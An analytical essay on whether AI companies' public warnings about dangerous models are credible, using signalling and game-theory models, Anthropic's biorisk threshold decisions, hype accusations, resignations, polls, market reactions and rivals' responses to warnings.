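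Anthropic judged that the model hadn't crossed CB-2, but still added protections against the danger that CB-2 describes. New filters kept Fable 5's users away from its most advanced biological abilities, which Anthropic planned to offer to vetted researchers through Mythos 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, which must have annoyed many legitimate users. An outsider can learn more about how worried Anthropic was from those blocked questions than from the words "does not cross".

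Anthropic added a safeguard that it could build quickly and later relax, but put off the slower, more expensive work of strengthening its security. It kept the ASL-3 security controls and acknowledged that a determined, well-funded state would have a significant chance of getting at the model's unrestricted biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. It rated the overall risk from new weapons as low, but higher than for any previous Anthropic model.

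The verdict on Mythos 5 may have been under less pressure than the ones Karnofsky described, because in February Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. But the standard of proof seems to have changed too. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would probably have had to treat a model this close to the threshold as though it had crossed it. Anthropic had also revised one of its chemical and biological thresholds in May, so an outsider would want to know whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the earlier version.

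Anthropic judged that a later model, Mythos 5.1, also fell short of CB-2, again with some uncertainty, and kept the same biological safeguards on the public version. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an independent assessment of the public evidence, notes that the conclusion depends heavily on tests run by people, which are hard for outsiders to repeat.

In the June card, Anthropic says it may give less detail about whether a model has crossed a threshold if it has put enough safeguards in place. That makes sense for a company deciding what to do next, because the answer wouldn't change its safeguards. But outsiders would lose evidence about how dangerous the model is when they most depend on Anthropic's opinion that the safeguards are sufficient.

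### Making silence easier to read

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding warning levels below the main thresholds. Each would depend on something a company can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model's help or how often they have to correct it. The company would decide in advance which protections each result required. For example, Anthropic could have promised to restrict biology questions if generalists using a model did as well as specialists. Anthropic restricted Fable 5 at its own discretion, but with such a promise, the restrictions would have fulfilled a commitment that outsiders could check.

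Intermediate levels should also reduce the bias towards silence. A company has less to fear from admitting that its model has reached a level if the consequence is an extra filter instead of a pause.

Good thresholds would be hard to set. A company might promise to act if generalist teams took the top two places out of six, as they did in the rice exercise. But even if a model completely erased the specialists' advantage, generalists would take both places by chance only one time in five, so the warning would usually not be triggered. A reliable trigger would need more teams or a different measure. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* adds that dangerous abilities are harder to observe and measure in biology than in cybersecurity, where experts had a clearer idea of which milestones to watch for.

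Fixed test dates would reduce the number of companies that stay silent because they haven't tested. In the earlier example, a silent company got $42 million when only half the companies had tested their models. If nine in ten had tested, companies with doubtful models would publish their results, and a silent company would get only $27.5 million. Anthropic's promise to publish a Risk Report, which assesses the danger from all its models, every three to six months should help in a similar way, because anyone can notice a missing report. But a schedule doesn't guarantee good tests, and it could even encourage a company to choose quick ones, which Anthropic has found inconclusive in biology.

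A company could also promise to publish its results whatever they show. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It later judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the relevant threshold, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published the report anyway. Consistent reporting lets readers examine the evidence even when the company's conclusion is doubtful, whereas publishing only good news gives them reason to assume the worst whenever a report is missing.

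Karnofsky hopes that Risk Reports will be more candid because they are supposed to describe the risk "whatever it is", without automatically triggering drastic consequences. He is probably right that this removes a reason to understate the danger. But it also makes it easier for a company to report a serious danger and then carry on as before. A reasonable compromise would be for such a report to trigger modest duties that were fixed in advance.

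Some biological results are too dangerous to publish in full, and a company may want to keep others from its rivals. It can still state whether each result was above or below a threshold it set beforehand. The Mythos 5 card does this for several tests. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic considered any score above 0.80 notable, and the model scored 0.77 and 0.91. Anthropic attributed the lower score to shorter answers that skipped some of the steps graders were looking for, rather than to weaker ability. A company could explain away a high score just as easily to play down a danger, so companies should also say before the test what they will do if the model exceeds the threshold.

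## When a warning is also an advertisement

A company that announces a danger in public can't choose who hears about it. Investors may take the announcement as evidence that the model is powerful, and officials may take it as a reason to regulate. If the company has a reason to exaggerate the danger to one audience and understate it to the other, having to tell both the same thing can help keep it honest. If exaggerating would help it with both, outsiders have more reason to doubt the warning.

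### One message, two audiences

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a speaker who knows which of two things is true and can claim either without penalty. Each of two audiences then chooses between two responses and wants the one that fits the truth. An audience that hears the speaker in private can believe him only if he has no reason to lie in either case. In public, whether he has a reason to lie depends on how both audiences' responses together would affect him.

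Suppose a company knows whether its model is dangerous. These invented figures show how much better off it would be telling the truth than claiming the opposite.

| The model is | With investors | With the government | With both, in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| Harmless | −4 | 5 | 1 |

In private, the company would tell investors that its model was dangerous whether or not it was, because they pay more for powerful models. It would always tell the government that the model was harmless, to avoid regulation. Neither audience could learn anything from these private claims. In public, the company does better by telling the truth whether the model is dangerous or harmless, so both audiences can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

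A warning is credible only if the company's gain from investors' excitement or its loss from regulation depends on whether the warning is true. Here, investors' excitement is worth 6 to a company with a powerful model, which it can go on to sell, but only 4 to a company that will disappoint them. Regulation reduces the company's payoff by 5 if its model is harmless, but only by 3 if the model is dangerous, because the rules may spare it an accident. If the gain and the loss were each the same in both cases, the company would benefit from lying in one of them, unless the two amounts were equal.

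A second audience can also destroy credibility. Suppose the company and the government both want to deal with real dangers and leave harmless models alone, so the company gains 3 from telling the government the truth, whether or not its model is dangerous. The government could then believe a private briefing. But if the company makes its claim in public, it gains 4 from investors by calling a harmless model dangerous. That outweighs the 3 it gains by being honest with the government, so neither audience can trust the claim. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. If the company gained only 2 from investors by calling a harmless model dangerous, the government's presence would keep it honest with both audiences.

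Private briefings deserve some weight because investors are not their audience. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic said it briefed senior American officials about Mythos before announcing it. But a company that is about to make a public announcement has to tell officials the same story, so its investors still influence what it tells them.

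Sometimes a speaker does best by staying vague. In another of Farrell and Gibbons' examples, a boss has two candidates for one promotion and wants to keep both. Either would leave if she knew the other had been chosen, so the boss tells them nothing and both stay. An AI company could benefit in the same way from announcing that its model "may" have reached a danger level. Investors might conclude that the model is powerful, while officials conclude that the danger is unproven. The company might also say "may" because it doesn't know, which is the reason Anthropic and OpenAI both gave in 2025.

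In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov tested this kind of communication in a laboratory. Participants conveyed more information in games where the theory allows honest communication than in games where it predicts uninformative messages. Adding a second audience also changed what the sender told the first.

### Adding advertising value to the condition

If V stands for the advertising value of a warning, the condition for separating sincere companies from opportunistic ones becomes

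C_S − A ≤ R + V ≤ C_H + pF.

In the earlier example, a V of 5 raises the smallest expected penalty pF from 9 to 14. If the chance of exposure is 0.3, the smallest penalty F rises from 30 to about 47.

Exposing fake safeguards may not take V away. A company caught without the filters it announced loses its reputation for care, but investors may still believe that its model is powerful. Suppose an exposed company loses all of R but keeps all of V. With a 0.9 chance of exposure, no penalty was needed when there was no advertising value, because the company would almost certainly lose its reward, but now F must be at least 5.6. With a 0.3 chance, F must be about 37, up from 20.

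Advertising value also makes motives harder to infer. When V is 5, a company that doesn't believe its own warning will still pay 6 for real safeguards if R exceeds 1.

V can also be negative. If a warning frightens away customers worth 5, the total reward in the example falls to 5, and a penalty of about 13 is enough at p = 0.3. The sincere company, with its net cost of 2, still declares. So the hype dispute is partly about whether V is positive, and nobody has measured V directly for an AI company.

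### The charge of hype

AI companies were accused of using safety warnings as advertising before the current safety frameworks existed. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several plausible paragraphs. It initially released only a much smaller version, saying that people might use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others or send spam. It then released larger versions in stages. By the time it published the full model in November, two computer science graduates had built their own copy, and OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

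Critics said that OpenAI had used fear to get attention for its research. Holding the model back cost OpenAI no revenue, since it wasn't selling the model. But OpenAI had presented the decision as an experiment in how researchers should release risky work, and you can try out a precaution before you're sure you need it. The episode is better evidence that OpenAI overestimated the danger than that it was insincere.

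In April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar accusation against Anthropic. Anthropic had just restricted Mythos to selected partners, and Amodei had repeated his fear that AI would cause a serious employment crisis. Altman called this "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). Altman knows how AI companies attract customers, but he also had an interest in persuading Anthropic's customers that Mythos was less remarkable than they had heard. Five months later OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra Critical.

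Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes a more careful version of the charge, arguing that a warning can be sincere and still help to sell AI, whether or not the people who issue it intend that. AI is extremely expensive to build, its business model is still speculative, and OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public. Investors need a reason to value these companies so highly, and a technology that could end civilisation also sounds capable of routine office work.

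The argument that a warning can also be an advertisement fits declared escalations fairly well. The skills that let a model break into a computer system also help a company test its own defences, so "our model is dangerously good at hacking" comes close to describing the product. The argument fits biological weapons less well because few customers want help with anything that resembles making them, although drug companies do want a model that is good at biology.

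Companies may also hope that frightened governments will adopt rules that suit them. Suppose safety tests cost every developer $20 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2 per cent of its revenue on the tests, but a start-up with $50 million would spend 40 per cent. If the start-up gave up, the larger company might gain more from reduced competition than it spent on the tests. It could then exaggerate the danger and support regulation without caring about safety. In the two-audience model, investors and the government would both reward it for exaggerating.

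How plausible this is depends on the rules. A rule that applies only to the largest developers, such as California's requirement to publish a safety framework, doesn't burden start-ups more than established companies. Limits on how fast the most capable models improve would also first restrict the companies that build them, though they could protect those companies' lead if competitors had to stop at a lower level of capability.

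A related complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that militaries already use AI systems to kill people. The same story, ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), lists surveillance, data centres' environmental effects and hacking incidents as other issues that companies might prefer to avoid. The complaint is stronger against general warnings about superintelligence than against declared escalations. For example, Anthropic drew attention to hacking, one of the listed issues, when it said that Mythos could break into computer systems.

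### The case for sincerity

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) calls all these theories clearly false. He begins with experts who have nothing to sell, citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Most were academics without company ties. More than half of those surveyed thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control. Seventy-two per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority.

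Two of the three scientists often called the godfathers of AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, now warn the public about it. Hinton left a job at Google to do so. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. If warning of doom were simply good business, LeCun would have as much reason to do it as anyone.

This is good evidence that AI companies didn't invent the concern to sell their products. It has much less bearing on a particular declaration, because a professor who thinks there's a 10 per cent chance of extinction this century hasn't examined whether Claude Opus 4 could help someone make a biological weapon.

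Alexander then shows that some company leaders held these views before they had companies to promote. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a long debate about the dangers of superintelligence. He didn't work in the technology industry then, OpenAI didn't exist, and Anthropic wouldn't be founded for another eight years, so he can't have adopted those beliefs to raise its value. In a 2017 interview, when he was an ordinary OpenAI employee, he said he hoped competing developers would cooperate on safety. That year he also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI developers to avoid an arms race.

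Someone who sincerely fears AI can still time an announcement to suit a funding round, or let colleagues choose the most dramatic test result for the headline. A sincere warning can also be mistaken. People who expect AI to become enormously powerful are more likely than others to found AI companies, and they may be too quick to see signs of that power in their own models.

Even very strong evidence that a company is sincere may therefore do little to confirm its warning. Suppose sincere companies are right half the time when they warn that a model is dangerous, and opportunistic companies are right a quarter of the time. An outsider who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a company is sincere should put the chance that its warning is right at 40 per cent. If Alexander's evidence raises the chance of sincerity to 95 per cent, the chance that the warning is right rises only to about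 49 per cent. The outsider would need evidence about the model to raise it much further.

Alexander also thinks such a plot would be incredibly dumb. Telling people that your product might kill them does seem an odd way to win them over, and Serazio's own research on more than seventy AI commercials partly supports this. He found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, and commercials have shown AI organising a book club and writing a child's fan letter. Companies apparently prefer to reassure ordinary consumers, but warnings may still impress investors and large business customers, who choose products differently.

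### People who give something up

An employee who resigns in protest and warns of danger bears a personal cost, whereas the people who write a company's warning usually keep their salaries and shares.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of working on model training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a post on 8 September, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that neither company was acting responsibly. Fortune (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views within two days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that others had said much the same before.

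Alexander writes that Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in Anthropic shares. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon left after only four months, and Anthropic employees can't keep any of their shares unless they stay for six, so he got none. He still has a financial interest in AI because he owns shares in OpenAI, but he had accused OpenAI as well.

An employee who didn't believe the warning would have lost the same shares by resigning, so the loss is evidence of belief only if such a person would have had too little to gain by leaving. Suppose the shares were worth $1 million and the publicity was worth $200,000 in speaking fees and job offers. An employee who cared only about money would stay, because resigning would lose him $800,000. One who thought his work might help to kill people could reasonably accept that loss. If the publicity were worth $2 million, both might leave.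 Coxon couldn't have been confident that his post would attract so much attention when similar warnings hadn't, which makes it more likely that he meant it.

Similarly, when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although Alexander writes that this could have cost him $2 million in shares. He needed the freedom to criticise only if he planned to use it, so his refusal fits his later work warning about AI better than a wish for money.

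Coxon's resignation is strong evidence of what he believed and some evidence of what his colleagues believed. Anthropic's head of alignment, who still worked there, wrote that Coxon was "correct" about his colleagues' beliefs. The resignation is weaker evidence that Anthropic had been careless, because Coxon told Mills that he hadn't seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that the pressure to race would make it do so later. He also did not claim that a particular model had crossed a capability threshold.

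Outsiders also need to allow for the employees they never hear from. If 3,000 people work at a company and three resign with alarming statements, the public hears from those three. The others may disagree with them, may agree but think they can do more good by staying, or may want to keep their shares. Outsiders can't tell which from the number of resignations. Anonymous surveys of all employees would be more informative, especially with questions about specific models and safeguards.

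### What the public believes

Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, just after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call to slow down. About half thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing meant to make products seem more powerful or important, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points.

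People can believe that a leader is sincere without trusting him. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published two weeks later, found that 74 per cent of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Seventy-three per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86 per cent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Many Americans seem to accept the claim that AI could be dangerous while doubting that the companies are careful. These views are consistent, and holding both would make people more interested in independent checks than in further announcements.

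Concern doesn't always lead people to act. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. Twenty-seven per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Customers may be just as slow to act on distrust. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) ranks AI as the tenth most distrusted of the 198 categories tracked by the polling firm Morning Consult. Trust in AI had declined since October 2025, yet more people reported using it. If people keep using products from companies they distrust, losing their trust does those companies little harm.

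None of these results shows how a particular declaration changed anyone's mind. To find that out, pollsters would have to ask the same questions before and after an announcement, or show different announcements to randomly chosen groups. They could tell one group that a warning had raised the company's value and another that it had driven customers away.

In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read arguments about how much power the courts should have. A convicted criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker courts but was very persuasive when he argued for stronger ones. This suggests that people give more weight to a statement that seems to go against the speaker's interests. A reader who thinks a warning will hurt the company's sales should therefore find it more convincing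 than one who thinks the same warning is an advertisement.

### What investors did

Share prices reflect the views of investors with money at stake, but the evidence so far is indirect because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares when it issued the warnings described here. Researchers have to look at other companies' share prices instead.

When news of Mythos leaked in March 2026, shares in several cybersecurity companies fell 5 to 9 per cent during the day. They fell again after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, even though the industry was closely involved. On one Thursday, Zscaler lost 11.4 per cent, CrowdStrike 7.5 per cent, SentinelOne 5.4 per cent and Palo Alto Networks 3.9 per cent, according to CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*.

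These falls are consistent with the idea that danger implies power. Investors may have concluded that a model this good at finding flaws would compete with security companies' products. If so, they took Anthropic's warning partly as news about a competitor's abilities, which would give the warning value as advertising. But the falls don't show how much Anthropic gained, and some may have had other causes. For example, analysts had recently published mixed assessments of how AI would affect Zscaler.

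Markets reacted differently in September. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei called for slower AI development, and Altman and Elon Musk supported him. On Monday, SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 10 per cent, while the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Samsung fell more than 6 per cent and more than 4 per cent respectively, according to 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026). Nvidia lost more than 3 per cent in New York, but Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) suggests that investors were separating companies that depend on endless AI spending from those that could profit by cutting it.

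SoftBank's fall is some evidence against the view that the call to slow down was a scheme to raise OpenAI's value. But Altman had also confirmed that OpenAI would postpone its stock market listing to 2027, which alone could have hurt SoftBank. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) lists other causes for that day's losses in New York. Oil prices rose after Saudi Arabia shut a pipeline, the yield on 30-year government bonds reached 5.38 per cent, and traders saw an 88 per cent chance of an interest rate rise that week. The S&P 500 fell by only 0.48 per cent.

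The two episodes suggest that investors distinguish between kinds of warning. Saying "our model is so powerful that we have to restrict it" may make a company look more valuable, whereas saying "we should all build more slowly" threatens the growth that investors are paying for. A declared escalation usually has some of both effects, because the company describes a powerful model and then limits its use. The sign of V could therefore depend on how severe the limits are.

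Event studies are the standard way to measure such reactions more carefully. As *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) explains, a researcher estimates how a company's shares normally behave, then checks whether they behaved differently in a short period around an announcement. Suppose a security company's shares usually move 1.5 per cent for every 1 per cent move in the market. If the market falls 1 per cent on the day of a warning and the shares fall 7.5 per cent, the unexplained fall is 6 percentage points. The period has to be short enough to contain no other important news, which rules out a day like 14 September. Even a clean result would measure investors' expectations, which may turn out to be wrong.

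### How officials responded

Before launching Project Glasswing, Anthropic briefed, among others, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect essential systems, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests new models. Anthropic also offered to help the US government evaluate Mythos, but Platformer couldn't establish at the time whether officials were accepting the offer. Relations were already bad. The government had tried to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and a judge had blocked the declaration while the case continued.

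Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, asked outside experts about Mythos because he knew readers might suspect hype. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, called Glasswing "a big deal, and really necessary". He expected that in about six months, models anyone can download would match the leading ones at finding flaws. Stamos works for a cybersecurity company, which may benefit when people worry about hacking, but he had no obvious reason to help Anthropic sell Mythos.

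In September, President Trump dismissed the broader warnings of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China. David Sacks, who co-chairs his council of science advisers, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Yet ABC News reports that the administration was already evaluating some companies' models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and on 29 September Trump met AI executives at the White House. Governments have several audiences too, so a president may play down a danger in front of investors and voters while his officials investigate it.

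These reactions make it less likely that companies issued warnings to win favourable rules from this administration, since Trump had shown little interest in regulating AI. The companies could still have hoped to influence the midterm elections or a later Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson replied to the Associated Press that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, and an OpenAI spokesperson pointed out that it had recently paused training its most advanced models. OpenAI's answer is better because pausing training meant giving something up.

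### Warnings that come true, and warnings that don't

Audiences can learn over time whether to believe a company. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone deciding whether to trust a speaker whose motives are unclear. The speaker becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. This can keep speakers honest without a binding contract, but a speaker can sometimes benefit from exploiting a good reputation to deceive.

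If a company's credibility is worth 20 units over its next ten announcements, but one dramatic lie before a stock market listing would bring in 30, an opportunistic company will lie. A long record of accurate warnings is therefore least reassuring when the company has an unusual amount to gain from a false one.

False alarms can damage a company's reputation faster than accurate warnings build it. Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or opportunistic, and expects 90 per cent of warnings from sincere companies to prove accurate, compared with 60 per cent of those from opportunistic companies. One accurate warning would raise the outsider's estimate of the chance that the company is sincere from 50 to 60 per cent, while one false alarm would lower it from 50 to 20 per cent.

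Research on tornadoes suggests that people can die when warnings lose credibility. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared parts of the United States with different rates of past false alarms. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much areas typically differ) in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths.

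Forecasters can't eliminate false alarms without missing real tornadoes, but they can state how likely the danger is. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which participants decided whether to treat roads against ice. They followed advice less when it had often been wrong. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference, but adding the probability of freezing to the advice led to better decisions.

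AI companies could also state probabilities in their warnings. Suppose a company announces stronger safeguards whenever it sees a 20 per cent chance that a model is dangerous. If its estimates are well calibrated, about four in five of those models will turn out to be harmless. Publishing the estimates would let readers check, over many announcements, whether about a fifth of the models proved dangerous, instead of counting every harmless one as a false alarm.

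Even then, a warning that succeeds can look like a mistake, because the harm it predicted doesn't happen. Project Glasswing may be an example. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) compares thirteen companies that received Mythos (the twelve launch partners and IBM) with Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic doesn't allow to use its models, and with other large companies. The companies with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to the Chinese companies. The probability that attackers exploited a flaw in the products of companies with access before a fix existed fell by about 70 per cent relative to the Chinese companies and about 60 per cent relative to the other large companies.

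Suppose attackers would otherwise have exploited such flaws in ten of every hundred products, and Mythos reduced this to three. Newspapers would report the three attacks, but nobody could identify the seven that Mythos prevented, and a critic could reasonably ask why the catastrophe Anthropic warned about hadn't happened. The comparison companies make it possible to estimate how many attacks Mythos prevented. Anthropic didn't choose its partners at random, so the estimate could reflect other differences between the companies, but it is much better evidence than a count of disasters.

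Outsiders therefore have to look at places or times where the safeguard was absent to tell an averted harm from a false alarm. GPT-2 allows a rough test, because OpenAI released the full model in November 2019 and anyone could download it. If it had been as dangerous as OpenAI first suggested, the harm should have appeared after that. No wave of fake news clearly traceable to GPT-2 followed, which suggests that the fears about the model were exaggerated. But people had nine months to prepare before the full release, and some misuse would have been hard to trace.

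A company could make its warnings easier to test by stating in each one what harm it expects where its safeguards don't apply, and by when. For Mythos, Anthropic could have predicted how many more attacks companies outside Glasswing would suffer once other developers' models reached the same level.

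## How rival companies respond to a warning

When a company warns that its model is dangerous, competitors also learn that it has built a model capable enough to be dangerous. They may copy its precautions, do nothing, or speed up their own research so as not to fall behind. If they speed up, a warning that protects people from one dangerous model could lead competitors to build the next one sooner.

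*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) works out when a warning leads to pursuit by rivals and whether the warning still makes an accident less likely.

### What each company knows

Ding's model has two companies, A and B. A has just finished a safety evaluation, and B has a research plan that it can follow or accelerate, for example by starting a training run early. Events happen in this order:

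1. A learns three things that B can't see: whether the evaluation found proof of a dangerous ability, whether A's research has reached an advanced stage, and how much it would cost to report the proof. Reporting costs include outside validation and removing details that could help attackers.
2. If A has proof, it can publish a warning or stay silent. If it has none, it has to stay silent.
3. After a warning, outside defenders act on it, for instance by fixing vulnerable software.
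4. B sees whether A has issued a warning and decides whether to accelerate.

A warning proves that the danger exists but doesn't show how advanced A is. B can still make a good guess, because advanced projects find dangers more often. In Ding's numerical example, A finds a danger 20 per cent of the time. A is advanced in 70 per cent of those cases and 10 per cent of the others. Before hearing anything, B therefore puts the chance that A is advanced at 22 per cent.

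The example uses these values. The letters H and L stand for high (advanced) and low progress.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that A is advanced, given proof of danger | 0.7 |
| v_H, v_L | What B gains by accelerating if A is advanced, or is not | 10, 0 |
| c | What accelerating costs B in any case | 3 |
| h | B's extra expected loss from rushing when the danger is proven | 3 |
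| K_H, K_L | What A loses if B accelerates and A is advanced, or is not | 3, 1 |
| k | A's cost of reporting, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to C | 0 to 12 |
| b | A's private return to reporting, before costs | Varies |
| x | Chance that B accelerates after a warning | Worked out below |

B gains more by accelerating when A is advanced because there is a valuable lead to contest. But a proven danger also gives B a reason to be careful, since B would suffer in an accident too. B accelerates only if it thinks the chance that A is advanced is at least u, where

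u = (c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L) = (3 + 3 − 0) / (10 − 0) = 0.6.

Without any news, B would lose 1.4 on average by accelerating. If A had to publish every proven danger, B would put the chance that A was advanced at 70 per cent and would gain 1 on average by accelerating, because the news about A's progress would outweigh the news about the danger.

This depends on B being able to catch up. Ding notes that if A's lead were insurmountable, learning about it would discourage B. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, an earlier model, likewise finds that revealing rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the risk of disaster, because competitors compete less when they learn they are far apart but may compete harder when they learn they are close.

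### Why advanced companies withhold more often

Company A chooses whether to publish, and it warns only if its return, b, covers both the cost of reporting, k, and the expected loss from pursuit. That loss is larger when A is advanced (K_H x) than when it is less advanced (K_L x). A therefore warns when k is at most b − K_H x if it is advanced, and when k is at most b − K_L x if it is less advanced.

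With a return of b = 4, both kinds of company would warn whenever reporting cost less than 4, which is a third of the time, if B never accelerated. Seventy per cent of warnings would then come from advanced companies, so B would want to accelerate. If B always accelerated, with the same return, advanced companies would warn only when reporting cost less than 1, and the others when it cost less than 3. Only about 44 per cent of warnings would then come from advanced companies, so B would not want to accelerate.

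In the only stable outcome, B accelerates after 60.61 per cent of warnings. Among companies with proof of danger, 18.18 per cent of the advanced ones and 28.28 per cent of the others publish it. Exactly 60 per cent of warnings then come from advanced companies, which leaves B indifferent between its two options. With the same evidence, a company whose reporting cost is 3 warns if it isn't advanced but stays silent if it is.

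Real companies presumably don't decide at random, but Ding gets similar results when rivals differ in how much acceleration would cost them and nobody else can see those costs. Some rivals then accelerate after a warning and others don't.

Outsiders should therefore treat a voluntary warning as weaker evidence of progress than a finding the company had to publish. Silence is also harder to interpret, because the companies with the largest leads have an additional reason to withhold bad news.

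### When a warning reduces accidents

In the example, defenders who act on a warning reduce the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, but B raises it by 4 points if it accelerates. On average, a warning therefore reduces risk if the chance that B accelerates is below 75 per cent.

Part of A's return, b, comes from this protection. A would lose 25 in an accident, so reducing the probability of one by 3 percentage points is worth 0.75. The rest comes from outside rewards, such as a government payment, favourable publicity or legal protection for companies that report. The table shows what happens as the outside reward grows.

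| Outside reward | Total return, b | Chance of pursuit after a warning | Change in accident risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 11.4% | −0.0202 |
| 1.725 | 2.475 | 37.5% | −0.0394 |
| 3.25 | 4 | 60.61% | −0.0244 |
| 6.25 | 7 | 100% | +0.0767 |

The changes are small because warnings are rare. At a return of 4, only 4.24 per cent of all projects lead to a warning. Without any warnings, the chance of an accident would be 3.6 per cent.

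With no outside reward, A gains from a warning only because it makes an accident less likely. If A expected pursuit to add more risk than the defenders removed, it would bear the burden of reporting and end up in greater danger, so it would stay silent. So if A warns, it expects the overall risk to fall. B faces the same accident, so B benefits too. This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers, but with a return this low, every company might also stay silent because it expects a warning to make pursuit certain.

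An outside reward can make it worthwhile for a company to issue a harmful warning. At a return of 7, B always accelerates, so each warning raises the chance of an accident by 1 percentage point. A's expected accident losses rise by only 0.25. If A is advanced, it also loses 2 in competition with B, but the reward of 6.25 leaves it 4 ahead before reporting costs.

The advertising value of a warning has the same effect here as a government payment. If a dramatic announcement attracts investors, a company may make it even though it expects rivals to speed up enough to cancel out the protection.

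The best reward isn't always zero, because A ignores the harm an accident would do to B or anyone else. In the example, a reward of 1.725 reduces risk the most by encouraging additional warnings. But if an accident would harm A enough, any outside reward makes things worse. The guarantee can also fail without rewards if a warning mainly protects A's own customers while pursuit endangers other people.

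When the return doubles from 2 to 4, companies issue twice as many warnings and B pursues twice as large a share of them, so pursuit becomes four times as common. An observer who checked only the quality of the warnings would miss this harm, because every warning is still accurate and 60 per cent still come from advanced companies.

Ding assumes that every warning comes with proof, so the model doesn't cover hype. An opportunistic company with a harmless AI system can't issue a false warning, however large the reward. Ding also leaves out direct information about capability. Anthropic published summaries of Mythos's test results with its warning, so competitors didn't have to infer Anthropic's progress from the danger alone.

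### Telling defenders but not rivals

A company could avoid some pursuit by rivals by reporting the danger confidentially to the people who can fix it. Ding adds a confidential channel that B can't see. This channel reaches fewer defenders, so it reduces the chance of an accident by 2 points instead of 3. With the same outside reward of 3.25, a confidential report is worth 3.75 to A, compared with 4 for a public warning.

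An advanced company then gives up only 0.25 by reporting confidentially. If the expected loss from pursuit after a public warning were more than 0.25, every advanced company would report confidentially. Only less advanced companies would warn publicly, and B would have no reason to pursue them. The chance of pursuit therefore falls to 0.25 / 3, or 8.33 per cent, where an advanced company is indifferent between warning publicly and reporting confidentially.

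The next table compares the possible arrangements. The middle row applies Ding's formulas to a case that the paper's numerical example doesn't include.

| Available channels | Chance of pursuit after a public warning | Reduction in accident risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Public only | 60.61% | 0.0244 |
| Confidential only | No public warnings | 0.1250 |
| Both | 8.33% | 0.1593 |

Offering both public and confidential channels works best here because less advanced companies still warn publicly, which reaches more defenders. About a third of the advanced companies that report do so confidentially. More companies of both kinds report because they have less to fear from rivals' pursuit.

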